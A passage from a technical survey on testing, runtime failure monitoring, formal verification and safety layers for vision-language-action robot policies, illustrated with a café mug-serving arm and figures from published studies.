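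With plenty of simulated runs, the correction saves real trials when

Var(real − simulated) < Var(real),

which here means that the two runs disagree in no more than 11 of the 50 pairs. Adding simulated runs helps only up to a point. With 10,000, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 50 pairs, and a million would narrow the margin by less than a tenth of a point.

Badithela and colleagues saw both outcomes on a real arm that picked up toy kitchen items, with 60 paired tests at a time. For a policy trained on a single task, the paired results had a correlation of 0.72, and the method reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25%. For π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20%. When they left out π0's hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the method no longer saved any real trials. The simulated results separated the hard position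 from the easy ones, but could not be used to predict which objects would cause trouble in the easy ones.

The method doesn't require an accurate simulator, but it makes other assumptions. The team must draw all the scenes independently from the operating conditions and choose at random which to run on the real robot. If it picks the tables that are easiest to set up, the correction will fit only those tables. The team also needs a simulated copy of each real scene, and must keep the policy, the simulator and the scoring rules fixed. If it tuned the simulator to match the 50 pairs and then used the same pairs for the correction, it would hide the error the pairs are meant to measure. Badithela and colleagues could not fully meet the sampling condition, because most of their simulated objects came from a different collection than the 120 real objects.

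A team also can't calculate both margins and simply report the narrower one, because that gives it two chances to be wrong. One version of SureSim corrects for this by dividing the permitted error between the two calculations. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, describe a related method that stays valid even if the team checks the results after every real run and stops whenever it likes.

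With any of these methods, ruling out rare harms still takes many real runs. If nobody is scalded in the 10,000 simulated runs or the 50 real ones, the corrected estimate of the scalding rate is zero, but the 50 real runs rule out only rates above about 6%.

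## Runtime monitoring: detecting failure while the robot works

Tests before deployment can't find every failure, so some will first occur in the café. A runtime monitor runs during every episode, including those no tester thought of. For the mug arm, an ideal monitor would raise an alarm as soon as the gripper starts to tilt a full mug, while a safety layer could still prevent the spill.

### A score and a threshold

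Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, describe a monitor as a score *s*(*τ*ₜ), calculated from everything the robot has observed and done up to time *t*. A higher score means that the episode looks less like a success. With a threshold *δ*, the alarm time is

*T* = min { *t* : *s*(*τ*ₜ) > *δ* },

and there is no alarm if the score never exceeds *δ*. The detection rate is the share of failed episodes with an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of successful episodes with one. Lowering *δ* raises both, so neither figure means much without the other. Many papers also report the AUROC, which covers all thresholds at once. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failed episode gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, and guessing gives 0.5.

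A monitor can easily achieve a high detection rate if its alarms may come late. In LIBERO, failed episodes run until the time limit, so a timer that raised an alarm once an episode had lasted longer than 95% of successful ones would catch nearly all failures, with false alarms in 5% of successful episodes. But the robot could already have spilled a drink by the time the alarm came.

Monitors can do three jobs. The first is to detect an unfamiliar situation, such as a travel flask unlike anything in the training data. The second is to detect a failure under way, such as the arm continuing to the tray after the gripper has closed without grasping anything. The third and hardest is to predict a failure early enough to prevent it, for example when the next planned movement would knock over a glass.

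Robots often succeed in unfamiliar situations. Agia tested monitors on a simulated task in which two mobile robots close a box. Changing the size of the box cut the policy's success rate from 91% to 41%. One monitor measured how far the policy's internal representation of the scene was from those in earlier successful episodes. It raised an alarm in every episode with a changed box, including the successful ones. In the café, such a monitor might stop the arm at every new mug.

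### Conformal calibration

Most recent monitors get their threshold from conformal calibration, which needs only successful episodes. The simplest version works as follows:

1. The team runs the monitor on *n* successful episodes and records the highest score in each.
2. It chooses the false-alarm rate *α* that it can tolerate.
3. It sorts the *n* scores and takes the *k*-th smallest as the threshold, where *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.

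With 99 successes and *α* = 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If the mug arm then completes another successful episode under the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score exceeds the threshold only if it is among the five highest, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%.

This bound needs at least 19 successes, because with fewer the rule would select a score past the end of the list. Agia calibrated a real-robot test with ten successes, for which the lowest possible bound is 1/11, or about 9%.

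Scores also vary during a normal episode, since grasping a mug produces different scores from carrying it. *SAFE* (2025), which monitors the policy's internal features, therefore uses a threshold that changes over time. One form is *δ*ₜ = *μ*ₜ + *q* · *m*ₜ, where *μ*ₜ is the average score of successful episodes at time *t* and *m*ₜ is the normal spread of those scores. The quantile rule sets *q* from each episode's largest value of (*s*ₜ − *μ*ₜ)/*m*ₜ.

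Calibrating each step separately does not limit false alarms over a whole episode, because every step adds another chance of one. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches on OpenVLA. With separate thresholds, the alarm in failed episodes came on average 15% of the way through instead of 45%, counting a missed failure as an alarm at the end. But balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of successes without an alarm, fell from 74% to 62%.

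The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning the new episode and the calibration episodes could swap places without changing any probabilities. A new lamp, different mugs or a retrained model can break this condition. *SAFE* calibrates on tasks from training and applies the threshold to new tasks, where the bound may not hold. *SAFECAST* (2026) builds on SAFE's method and focuses on this problem.

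Even when the condition holds, the 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have collected. The threshold from one set of 99 successes could easily have a true rate anywhere from 2% to 10%. The guarantee also doesn't cover detection. A monitor that raised alarms at random in 5% of episodes would satisfy it while missing 95% of failures. Agia points out that guaranteeing detection would require calibrating on failed episodes as well as successful ones. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) sets bounds on both missed failures and false alarms. On unseen tasks, those bounds held in up to 86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for the other methods it tested.

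### Disagreement among sampled actions

For policies that start from random noise, the variation among action chunks sampled for the same camera image can reveal trouble. Agia's monitor, Sentinel, which first appeared in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), compares samples from one query with samples from the next. If the mug arm plans 50 actions and executes ten before it plans again, the two plans overlap for 40 steps. At each query the monitor samples a batch of chunks, measures the statistical distance *D* between the old and new batches over the overlap, and adds it to a running total:

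*η*ₜ = Σ *D*(old plan, new plan).

The total grows quickly when the arm repeatedly switches between plans, such as passing a glass on the left or on the right. Calibration requires only successful episodes.

In the box task, this score detected 99% of failures with a 6% false alarm rate, and the rate was only 7% in the scenes with a changed box. The score works less well when a policy fails consistently, and it detected only 44% of failures in tests where robots mostly stalled or drifted off course.

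*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a monitor that also needs no failed episodes and combines two signals. The first measures how unfamiliar the scene is. A small network learns, on successful episodes, to copy the outputs of a second network with fixed random weights, and its copying error is larger on unfamiliar inputs. The second signal is the entropy of the sampled actions, a measure of how widely they scatter. FIPER raises an alarm only if both signals, each summed over a short time window, exceed their thresholds.

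Römer and colleagues use entropy because variance can't distinguish a clear choice between plans from confusion. Suppose half the sampled plans would move the hand toward a mug 10 cm to the left and half toward one 10 cm to the right. The variance is 100 cm², although either plan would work. If the plans are spread evenly over the 20 cm between the mugs, most would miss both, but the variance is about 33 cm². With ten 2 cm bins, the entropy is 1 bit in the first case and 3.3 bits in the second.

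These signals vary greatly in how well they work on VLA models. *SAFE* measured an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 for Sentinel's consistency score with π0-FAST but only 0.47 to 0.48 with π0, which is no better than guessing. A team would therefore have to test the score on its own policy. Sampling also takes time. Liu and colleagues measured 224 milliseconds per query with 32 samples, compared with 67 for the policy alone.

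### The model's internal features

A VLA model computes thousands of intermediate values before each action. *SAFE* found that these values fall into the same region when the model is failing, even on different tasks. In one episode, they moved into this "failure zone" after the robot dropped a pot. SAFE trains a network of one or two layers to turn the values into a failure score. The training episodes are labelled only as successes or failures, so nobody has to mark when things went wrong.

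Across four combinations of model and benchmark, the two versions of SAFE averaged AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.82 on tasks seen in training and 0.78 and 0.77 on new ones. Methods that only measured distance from past episodes had larger drops on new tasks, with one falling from 0.88 to 0.53 in SimplerEnv.

Failed episodes become scarce as a robot improves. Liu and colleagues trained their monitor for OpenVLA on 300 episodes of a policy that failed almost half the time. If the mug arm fails in one episode in 100, collecting 150 failures would take about 15,000 episodes. Searching for failures in simulation could supply them sooner, if simulated failures look enough like real ones.

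Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid this problem by training only on successful demonstrations. Their probe is a single linear formula that estimates, from the internal values of π0.5, what fraction of the task remains. The monitor compares the estimate with the fraction that would remain in an average success of length *μ*:

score = estimated fraction remaining − (1 − *t*/*μ*).

If the arm normally needs 40 seconds, half the task should remain after 20. If the probe estimates that 80% remains, the score is the difference, 0.3. The expected remainder depends only on elapsed time and keeps falling when an arm stalls, so a stalled arm will eventually trigger an alarm.

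The table shows how many failures each monitor had detected at different points in the episode, at a 5% false-alarm rate. The test used 600 simulated episodes, half of them failures. Robometer is a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters that estimates progress from video. The training data for both Robometer and SAFE included failed episodes.

| | First quarter | Halfway | Three quarters | End |
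|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| SAFE, simple network | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| SAFE, network with memory | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| Robometer, further trained | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% |

By the halfway point, every monitor had caught fewer than two in five failures. Such late detection may be acceptable when an arm is slowly failing to stack plates, but it is little help against sudden mistakes.

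The probe also had trouble with a task much like the café's. On a real arm, its AUROC for telling failed moments from normal ones was 0.87 for stacking blocks but 0.26, worse than guessing, for pouring coffee beans without spilling. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that a spill takes up so little of the image that the model's internal values hardly change. But a probe trained only on other tasks scored 0.84 on the same pouring task, and each task had only 20 episodes, so these figures are very uncertain. The mug arm's owner would still have to test any such monitor on spills.

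### A vision-language model watching the video

The vision-language models in the section on test oracles assessed videos of finished episodes. A runtime monitor has to assess an episode still in progress, when an unfinished task may be normal. Sentinel runs a vision-language model alongside its consistency score to catch failures in which the robot's actions stay consistent. The prompt contains the task, the images so far, the elapsed time and the time limit. The model needs no training on the task and no examples of failed episodes.

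The history matters. When GPT-4o received only the latest image in the box task, it called every episode a failure. With the video, it detected 77% of failures and gave 9% false alarms. On a real robot that pushes a chair, with ten successes and ten failures, the results were as follows:

| | Failures detected | False alarms | Mean detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency score | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 s |
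| GPT-4o with video | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 s |
| Both together | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 s |

GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to reply. Agia reasonably argues that a stalled robot can wait that long, but a robot holding a tilting mug can't. Smaller models on local hardware respond faster. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured 2.3 seconds per step for an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model, with a balanced accuracy of 71%. The paper's own monitor, which reads the policy's internal features and learns from labelled failures, reached 84% in a thousandth of a second. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the vision-language model, because a single "failure" verdict at any step counted as an alarm, so occasional errors added up over an episode.

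### Predicted consequences of the next action

The signals so far describe the present, but ReAP, the monitor of Liu and colleagues, also estimates what the next action chunk will do. Its two parts both learn from labelled successes and failures. A detector scores the risk in the current camera image. A predictor takes the same image and the proposed chunk, estimates the detector's internal description of the scene after the movement, and scores the risk in that description. If the mug arm has a firm grip but is about to swing the mug into a glass, the current image looks fine and only the predictor can raise an alarm. The predictor's balanced accuracy fell from 76% to 67% when Liu and colleagues gave it actions from a different episode of the same task, which shows that it depends on the proposed movement.

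Their comparison is one of the few that measure lead time, the gap between the alarm and the start of the failure. The false-alarm rates in the table were calculated from the published balanced accuracies and detection counts. Timing is given as a share of episode length, averaged over detected failures.

| Monitor | Needs failed episodes | π0: detected / false alarms | π0: timing | OpenVLA: detected / false alarms | OpenVLA: timing |
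|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel's consistency score | no | 94% / 78% | 7.6% before | – | – |
| FIPER | no | 85% / 12% | 17.7% after | 68% / 7% | 48.7% after |
| SAFE, simple network | yes | 84% / 11% | 1.9% after | 49% / 12% | 5.0% after |
| ReAP | yes | 78% / 5% | 4.5% before | 81% / 27% | 8.1% before |

The consistency score's early warnings on π0 are not useful, because it also raised an alarm in most successful episodes. ReAP's result on π0 is the most encouraging. It warned of failures an average of about 24 steps ahead in episodes of 535 steps, or a little over two seconds at ten steps a second. But this average leaves out the failures that ReAP missed, and the timings are approximate because a vision-language model marked when each failure began.

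ReAP raises an alarm if either part exceeds its threshold, which weakens the conformal bound on the false-alarm rate from *α* for each part to 2*α* for the pair. In one test on OpenVLA with *α* = 15%, ReAP gave false alarms in 21 of 75 successful runs (28%) and detected 62 of 75 failures. Requiring both parts to agree, as FIPER does with its two signals, would have cut the false alarms to six but detected only 41 failures. The better rule for the café depends on whether a spill is worse than several needless stops.

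Because ReAP needs only images and proposed actions, a team can keep using it when the policy changes, though it becomes less accurate. A version trained on OpenVLA's episodes reached a balanced accuracy of 82% on π0, compared with 87% for one trained on π0 itself. A version trained on π0's episodes reached 68% on OpenVLA, compared with 77% for one trained on OpenVLA itself.

### OGAM: from failed tests to a monitor

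*OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026) connects monitoring to systematic testing. It takes the objects and sentence patterns of LIBERO's Goal suite, which combine to form 234 instructions, and uses pairwise testing to reduce these to 90. Three were original benchmark tasks, leaving 87 new instructions in one kitchen scene. A language model labelled 24 as feasible, 62 as infeasible and one as hazardous. Human reviewers agreed with 74 of these labels, and most disagreements were about what "put X in Y" means when Y is not a container.

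OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, UniVLA and π0.5 completed none of the 24 feasible instructions, although all four succeeded at all ten original tasks. In 17 of the 24 cases, OpenVLA performed or visibly attempted a task from its training instead. Ide and colleagues had found that models choose correctly among the ten Goal tasks, but apparently they can't recombine them. The test used versions fine-tuned for this benchmark, so the original models might do better. In 13 of the 87 episodes, OpenVLA's substitutions created a hazard that nobody had asked for, such as tipping over a wine bottle or leaving a stove on.

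Successful and failed runs often differed in which objects the model attended to, and the monitor relies on this difference. At each query, it does the following:

1. It calculates how strongly each patch of the image influences the next action, using the model's attention weights and their gradients.
2. It adds up these values for each object in the scene.
3. It sorts the totals into four channels: the objects in the instruction, the strongest competing object, all remaining objects and the gripper. For "put the mug on the tray", the first channel covers the mug and the tray, and a glass might be the strongest competitor.
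4. It compares the four channels over time with those of a successful run of a similar task.

Two good runs may proceed at different speeds, so the comparison uses dynamic time warping. If *c*(*i*, *j*) is the difference between moment *i* of the current run and moment *j* of the reference, the cheapest alignment up to that point costs

*D*(*i*, *j*) = *c*(*i*, *j*) + min{ *D*(*i* − 1, *j*), *D*(*i*, *j* − 1), *D*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1) }.

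Like the Fréchet distance, this measure lets either run pause, but it adds up the differences instead of taking the largest. The monitor calculates two scores from it. The first is high when the run so far doesn't match any opening portion of the reference, as when the arm goes for the glass. The second stays high until the whole reference sequence has appeared, which catches an arm that freezes. After an initial two seconds of settling, the monitor stops the robot if either score stays above its threshold for three seconds.

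Darwish and colleagues tested the monitor on 130 rewordings of the ten original tasks. An episode could last up to 20 seconds.

| Policy | Failures stopped | False stops | Median stop time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 58 of 67 (87%) | 3 of 63 (4.8%) | 10.3 s |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13 of 15 (87%) | 5 of 115 (4.3%) | 9.6 s |
| UniVLA | 24 of 25 (96%) | 3 of 105 (2.9%) | 11.5 s |
| π0.5 | 11 of 11 (100%) | 5 of 119 (4.2%) | 5.0 s |

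These are good results for a monitor that needs no failed episodes for training or calibration. With the same stopping rule, a SAFE-style probe trained on labelled failures stopped between 73% and 100% of failures, and no other signal reached 87% on all four policies. However, the perfect score for π0.5 is based on only 11 failures, so the true rate could be as low as 76% at 95% confidence. The false-stop rates are close to 5% because the monitor was calibrated to that target.

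The monitor also stopped all 87 runs with the new instructions. That is weak evidence, because none of those runs succeeded and a monitor that stopped every run would have done as well.

Darwish and colleagues do not claim a finite-sample bound on false stops, because they used the same successful episodes to estimate normal behaviour and to set the threshold. Using separate sets restores the bound for exchangeable episodes, but average detection then fell to 76% for OpenVLA-OFT and 84% for UniVLA. They ran all the tests in simulation with fixed object positions, and worked out afterwards from recorded episodes when the monitor would have stopped the robot. The tests varied only the wording, which probably favours a monitor that detects attention to the wrong object. In most of the failures the monitor did not detect, the model attended to the right object but the gripper missed it. Such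 failures may be the most common kind for the mug arm.

The rule can't stop the arm in the first five seconds, and after that, it reacts only when a deviation has lasted three seconds. It can save time by ending a hopeless attempt, but it can't protect a hand that suddenly enters the gripper's path.

### When most alarms are false

Over the four policies, OGAM stopped 90% of failures and 4% of successes. Suppose a café chain's arms run 1,000 episodes a day, 1% of which would fail, and a monitor performs equally well there. It stops 9 of the 10 failures, but also about 40 of the 990 successes. Only 9 of the 49 stops are real, or 18%. In general, with failure rate *r*, detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f*,

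share of alarms that are real = *rd* / (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

Test results can hide how often a monitor will stop the robot needlessly in daily use, because test sets contain a far higher share of failures. In OGAM's 520 test episodes, 23% failed, and 87% of the stops were for real failures. As the policy improves, that second figure falls. If only 0.1% of episodes failed, about one stop in 45 would be for a real failure, and the staff might well start restarting the arm without looking.

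For half the stops to respond to real failures at a 1% failure rate, the team would have to cut the false alarm rate to 0.9% without losing any detections. Conformal calibration at that level takes at least 109 successful episodes, which are easy to collect, but the higher threshold would miss more failures.

A second check could help more. If a vision-language model reviewed each alarm and confirmed 90% of the real ones and 10% of the false ones, about eight real and four false alarms would remain each day. This estimate depends on the two monitors making unrelated errors, which is doubtful if both rely on the same camera. The review would also take a second or more, during which the arm would have to pause safely.

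Whether 40 needless stops a day are acceptable depends on how much work they cause and what the nine real ones prevent. If staff need a minute to check each stop, the needless ones take 40 minutes a day across the chain. That is little time to spend on preventing nine spills of hot coffee, but a lot if the alarms come after the mugs have tipped over.

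## Formal verification and safety layers: what can be proved

The mug arm's owner would like something stronger than an alarm: a guarantee that the gripper never strikes anyone, whatever the VLA model outputs. Formal verification aims at guarantees of this kind, which hold for every input in a defined set. A proof needs three ingredients:

- a specification, such as "the gripper moves at no more than 0.6 m/s while a person is within 1 m";
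- a model of the system and its surroundings, which here means equations for the arm, its sensors and the people nearby;
- a proof method, usually a program that shows that no input breaks the specification, finds one that does, or runs out of time.

The proof applies to a mathematical model of the system. If the real arm brakes more slowly than the model assumes, the gripper may hit someone even though the proof is valid.

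### Bound propagation on two neurons

Suppose a tiny network sets the gripper's speed *v*, in metres per second, from the distance *x* to the nearest person, in metres:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*), *h*₂ = max(0, *x* − 0.5), *v* = *h*₁ − *h*₂.

The specification is that *v* never exceeds 0.6 for any *x* between 0 and 1. Testing a thousand distances would leave the distances in between unchecked, but bound propagation covers the whole range at once. As *x* runs from 0 to 1, *h*₁ stays between 0 and 1 and *h*₂ between 0 and 0.5. The largest speed these two ranges allow is 1 − 0 = 1, which is above 0.6, so this attempt doesn't prove the specification. The bound is too high because it combines the *h*₁ of a distant person with the *h*₂ of a close one.

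Splitting the range of *x* into tenths proves the specification. For *x* between 0.9 and 1, *h*₁ is at most 1 and *h*₂ is at least 0.4, so *v* is at most 0.6. The other nine intervals also give 0.6 or less.

Keeping formulas instead of ranges works even better. Below 0.5 m the second neuron outputs zero, so *v* = *x*, which is at most 0.5. Above 0.5 m both neurons are active, and *v* = *x* − (*x* − 0.5) = 0.5. Checking these two cases therefore gives the exact maximum of 0.5.

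A network with 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons, far too many to check one by one. Verification tools instead enclose each neuron's output between straight lines, which gives one bound that covers all combinations. Where that bound is too loose, they split a neuron into its active and inactive cases and try again, a method called branch and bound. The best tools have converged on running branch and bound on graphics processors, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

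### How large a network the tools can handle

Each problem in the competition consists of a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems in the main track, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. The table compares some of the competition's networks with a VLA model. (The tools did not necessarily settle every problem set for these networks.)

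| Network | Parameters | Inputs the proof has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | ranges of five measurements |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | one 32 × 32 image, each value changed by up to 1/255 |
| Indoor object recognition | 466,000–7.4 million | camera shifts of about 0.01 mm or turns of about 0.00025° |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | one image, with anything from one pixel to all 150,528 values changed |
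| OpenVLA-7b | 7.6 billion | not in the competition |

OpenVLA-7b has 55 times as many parameters as the largest of these networks. It has about 100,000 times as many as the vision transformers, which are a fairer comparison because VLA models are also built from transformers. The sets of inputs are also small. VLATest moved the camera by up to 5 cm, 5,000 times the shift in the indoor problems. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that many tools accept only feedforward networks of shallow or moderate depth.

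The tools can give wrong answers. Under the strictest rules for accepting a counterexample, three of the seven tools gave a total of 62 answers that were incorrect or lacked a required counterexample. Most came from SobolBox, which relies on sampling and doesn't guarantee sound proofs, and none came from α,β-CROWN. Because of rounding, some inputs violated the specification on one machine and met it on another. Kaulen and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to output a proof that other software can check.

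### Obstacles that faster tools would not remove

Even a tool that could handle 7.6 billion parameters would need a specification, and nobody can write "a person is near" as a condition on pixels. Most image problems in the competition avoid this by starting from one picture and allowing tiny changes. For the mug arm, such a proof would cover slightly noisier copies of one photograph of a guest's hand, but not another hand or the same hand in a glove. A team could define "near" with a second network that detects people, but the proof would then show only that the arm slows down whenever the detector responds, and would not cover anyone the detector misses.

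The proof also has to cover the whole control loop. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) writes the loop as

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *C*(*P*(*s*ₜ))),

where *s* is the physical state, *P* the camera, *C* the controller and *f* the physics. To follow a whole set of states around this loop, a tool needs a formula for *P*, and a real camera doesn't come with one. Researchers therefore train a network to imitate the camera. One VNN-COMP problem does this for an aircraft taxiing on the ground. A generator draws the view from two numbers for the aircraft's position and heading and two for everything else that varies, so the tool has to consider four inputs instead of thousands of pixels.

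*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) also feeds random inputs to its imitation camera. It divides the starting states into cells, samples each cell for failures, and then tries to prove that the cells where it found none are free of them. In both cases the proof covers only views that the imitation can produce, so it doesn't apply to a guest in a black sleeve if the imitation never produces one. Someone still has to test the imitation by comparing it with real images.

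A guarantee can also be statistical, limiting the probability of failure rather than ruling it out for every input. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) bounds the probability of an unsafe run, at a stated confidence, for the environment that supplied the data. The bound would no longer apply to the café if it had new lamps or a different crowd of guests, much as these changes would invalidate a monitor's calibration.

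Control loops are hard to verify even without a camera. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compared four tools on 12 control problems in which small networks receive measurements of the physical state directly, with at most 12 state variables per problem. One tool, CORA, proved 14 of its 23 cases, found violations in seven and left two open. In one of the open cases, a spacecraft docking, simulated runs looked stable, but the calculated set of possible positions grew too large to be useful. Small overestimates compound. If every step widened the bounds by 1%, 300 steps would widen them twentyfold.

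Training can make a controller easier to verify. For a simple robot that drives around an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states instead of single states. Both networks had just two hidden layers of 64 neurons.

Contact adds uncertainty about the physics. Suppose a gripper squeezes a 0.4 kg mug with 5 newtons from each side. With a friction coefficient of 0.8, 2.5 newtons from each side would be enough to hold it. If the mug is wet and the coefficient is 0.2, it takes 9.8 newtons. A proof has to cover this whole range, so it can't establish that the mug stays in the gripper. Squeezing harder would make the proof possible for ceramic mugs, but it would crush paper cups.

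Finally, a proof about a network depends on its exact parameter values, so the team has to redo the proof after retraining.

### Certificates for VLA models

Several groups have looked for guarantees that don't require analysing every neuron. In randomised smoothing, a program adds random noise to the camera image many times, queries the model on each copy and takes the most common action. If the model picks that action with probability *p*, which must exceed one half, then no change to the image smaller than

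*R* = *σ* · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result. Here *σ* is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. To measure a change, one squares the difference in every pixel value, adds up the squares and takes the square root.

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends this method to models that output text and to VLA models with a fixed list of actions, such as "close gripper". The usual analysis requires 10,000 to 100,000 noisy copies of each image, but the paper shows that this number can be cut by a factor of 100 to 1,000 with little loss.

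A calculation shows why, and also how small the guarantee is. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, *σ* is 0.25, and all of 100 noisy copies produce "stop". The 95% lower limit for *p* is 0.97, which gives *R* = 0.47. If all of 10,000 copies agreed, *R* would be 0.86, so a hundred times as many copies would not double it. A change of 0.47 is far smaller than the change caused by a hand entering the picture. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, it would shift each colour value by about a third of one brightness step out of 255.

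Such a certificate is useful against faint sensor noise or an attacker's nearly invisible pattern. It doesn't show that the action is right, since a model that consistently steers towards a guest would get the same certificate. Seferis and colleagues changed only the images, not the instructions, and they tested attacks on vision-language models, not on a robot.

*CertVLA* (2026) addresses larger changes in a small area, such as a printed patch that an attacker leaves on the table. It compares the robot's actions with predictions made while a mask hides the patch. If the differences stay within a tolerance at every query, the certificate covers the whole episode, even when the patch moves. For OpenVLA on LIBERO, the paper reports averages of 94% defended and 82.5% certified. The gap between the two rates was widest on the Object suite, at 96% and 64%. The certificate shows that the actions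 are consistent, but it guarantees task success only under a further assumption about the task.

*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) places a small calibrated interface between perception and the rest of the policy, then bounds the possible actions downstream of that interface. The step from the camera's position to the interface remains probabilistic, so the method does not yet provide an end-to-end guarantee.

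A more radical option is to replace the VLA model. *LEAP* (2026) points out that engineers can't check a VLA model's action until the robot carries it out, so they learn of a bad one from the failure itself. The paper instead proposes a policy written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs.

These results are far from proving that the mug arm won't hit anyone. They guarantee stability under narrow kinds of change, but the harm the owner worries about mostly comes from ordinary changes, such as a guest reaching for the sugar.

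### Proving a safety layer instead

The alternative is to leave the VLA model unproved and put a small controller between it and the motors. This safety layer changes or blocks any command that would break a stated limit. Many designs use a control barrier function, a quantity *h* that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit. The layer allows only commands that satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*,

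where *γ* is a gain chosen by the engineers. The margin may therefore shrink, but ever more slowly as it runs out.

Suppose the gripper must stay at least 0.1 m from any hand. If *d* is the distance between them, the safety margin is *h* = *d* − 0.1. When the hand is still and the gripper approaches at speed *v*, the margin changes at a rate of −*v*, so the condition becomes *v* ≤ *γ*(*d* − 0.1). With a gain *γ* of 1 per second, the layer caps the approach speed at 0.4 m/s at a distance of 0.5 m, 0.2 m/s at 0.3 m, and zero at 0.1 m. Starting from 0.5 m, even if the VLA model always commands full speed, the margin after *t* seconds is at least 0.4e⁻ᵗ metres. This never reaches zero, which proves that the gripper stays more than 0.1 m from the hand in this simple case.

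The layer changes the command as little as possible. If the model's command is 0.6 m/s towards the hand and 0.3 m/s sideways, the layer reduces the first speed to 0.4 m/s and leaves the second unchanged.

But if the guest's hand moves towards the gripper at 1 m/s from half a metre away, the condition requires the gripper to retreat at 0.6 m/s. If the arm can't move that fast, no command satisfies the condition and the guarantee no longer holds. To avoid this, engineers have to assume a maximum hand speed and keep the arm slow enough, or far enough away, from the start.

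Real controllers also work in steps. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) uses the discrete form *h*ₜ₊₁ ≥ (1 − *γ*)*h*ₜ. At 20 steps a second, a *γ* of 0.05 corresponds to the gain above, since a margin of 0.4 m may shrink by at most 2 cm per step. The paper extends the condition from the next step to a sequence of planned actions, which suits VLA models because they already output such sequences as action chunks.

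The Simplex architecture, an older design that Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, switches controllers instead of adjusting commands. The complex controller runs as long as a simple, formally verified one could still take over safely. A decision module checks this at every step and switches to the simple controller when the next step might make a safe takeover impossible.

For the mug arm, the simple controller might just brake at 2 m/s². From 0.6 m/s, the arm needs 0.6²/(2 × 2) = 0.09 m to stop. It covers another 0.03 m during one control step of 0.05 seconds. To stop 0.1 m from a motionless hand, the module therefore has to switch at a distance of 0.22 m or more. The proof covers the brake, the switching rule and the physics of the arm. It doesn't depend on the VLA model, so it still holds after every retraining, which is a large advantage when models change every few months.

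### Experiments with safety layers on VLA models

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, added a barrier layer called AEGIS to π0.5 without retraining the model. It works as follows:

1. A vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at the scene and names the single most critical obstacle.
2. An object detector finds that obstacle in the image, and depth cameras turn it into a cloud of points in space.
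3. The program discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre as likely errors, keeps the largest remaining cluster and fits the smallest ellipsoid around it.
4. A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper. The layer applies the barrier condition to the distance between the two and corrects the VLA model's command when necessary.

The team tested it over 1,600 episodes on SafeLIBERO, a set of 16 LIBERO tasks with obstacles added near the target or in the robot's path. A collision did not end an episode.

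| | No collision: π0.5 alone | No collision: with AEGIS | Task done: π0.5 alone | Task done: with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper moves but doesn't rotate | 18.7% | 77.9% | 50.9% | 68.1% |
| Gripper moves and rotates | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| Long tasks only, with rotation | 16.5% | 59.8% | 54.3% | 46.3% |

This is a large improvement, and on average the layer also helped the robot finish its task, because a knocked-over obstacle often blocks the target. The correction itself took a third of a millisecond per step. Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper can't collide with the obstacle, but collisions still occurred in 31% of episodes when the gripper could rotate.

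The collisions do not contradict the theorem, which assumes that the program identifies the right obstacle and that the ellipsoid completely encloses it. Hu and colleagues trace most of the remaining collisions to failures of these assumptions. The second assumption is doubtful because the method discards the farthest fifth of the points, which on a mug could well include the handle. The theorem also covers only the gripper, so the arm's elbow may still hit something. It covers only one obstacle, whereas a robot at a café table would have to avoid several guests.

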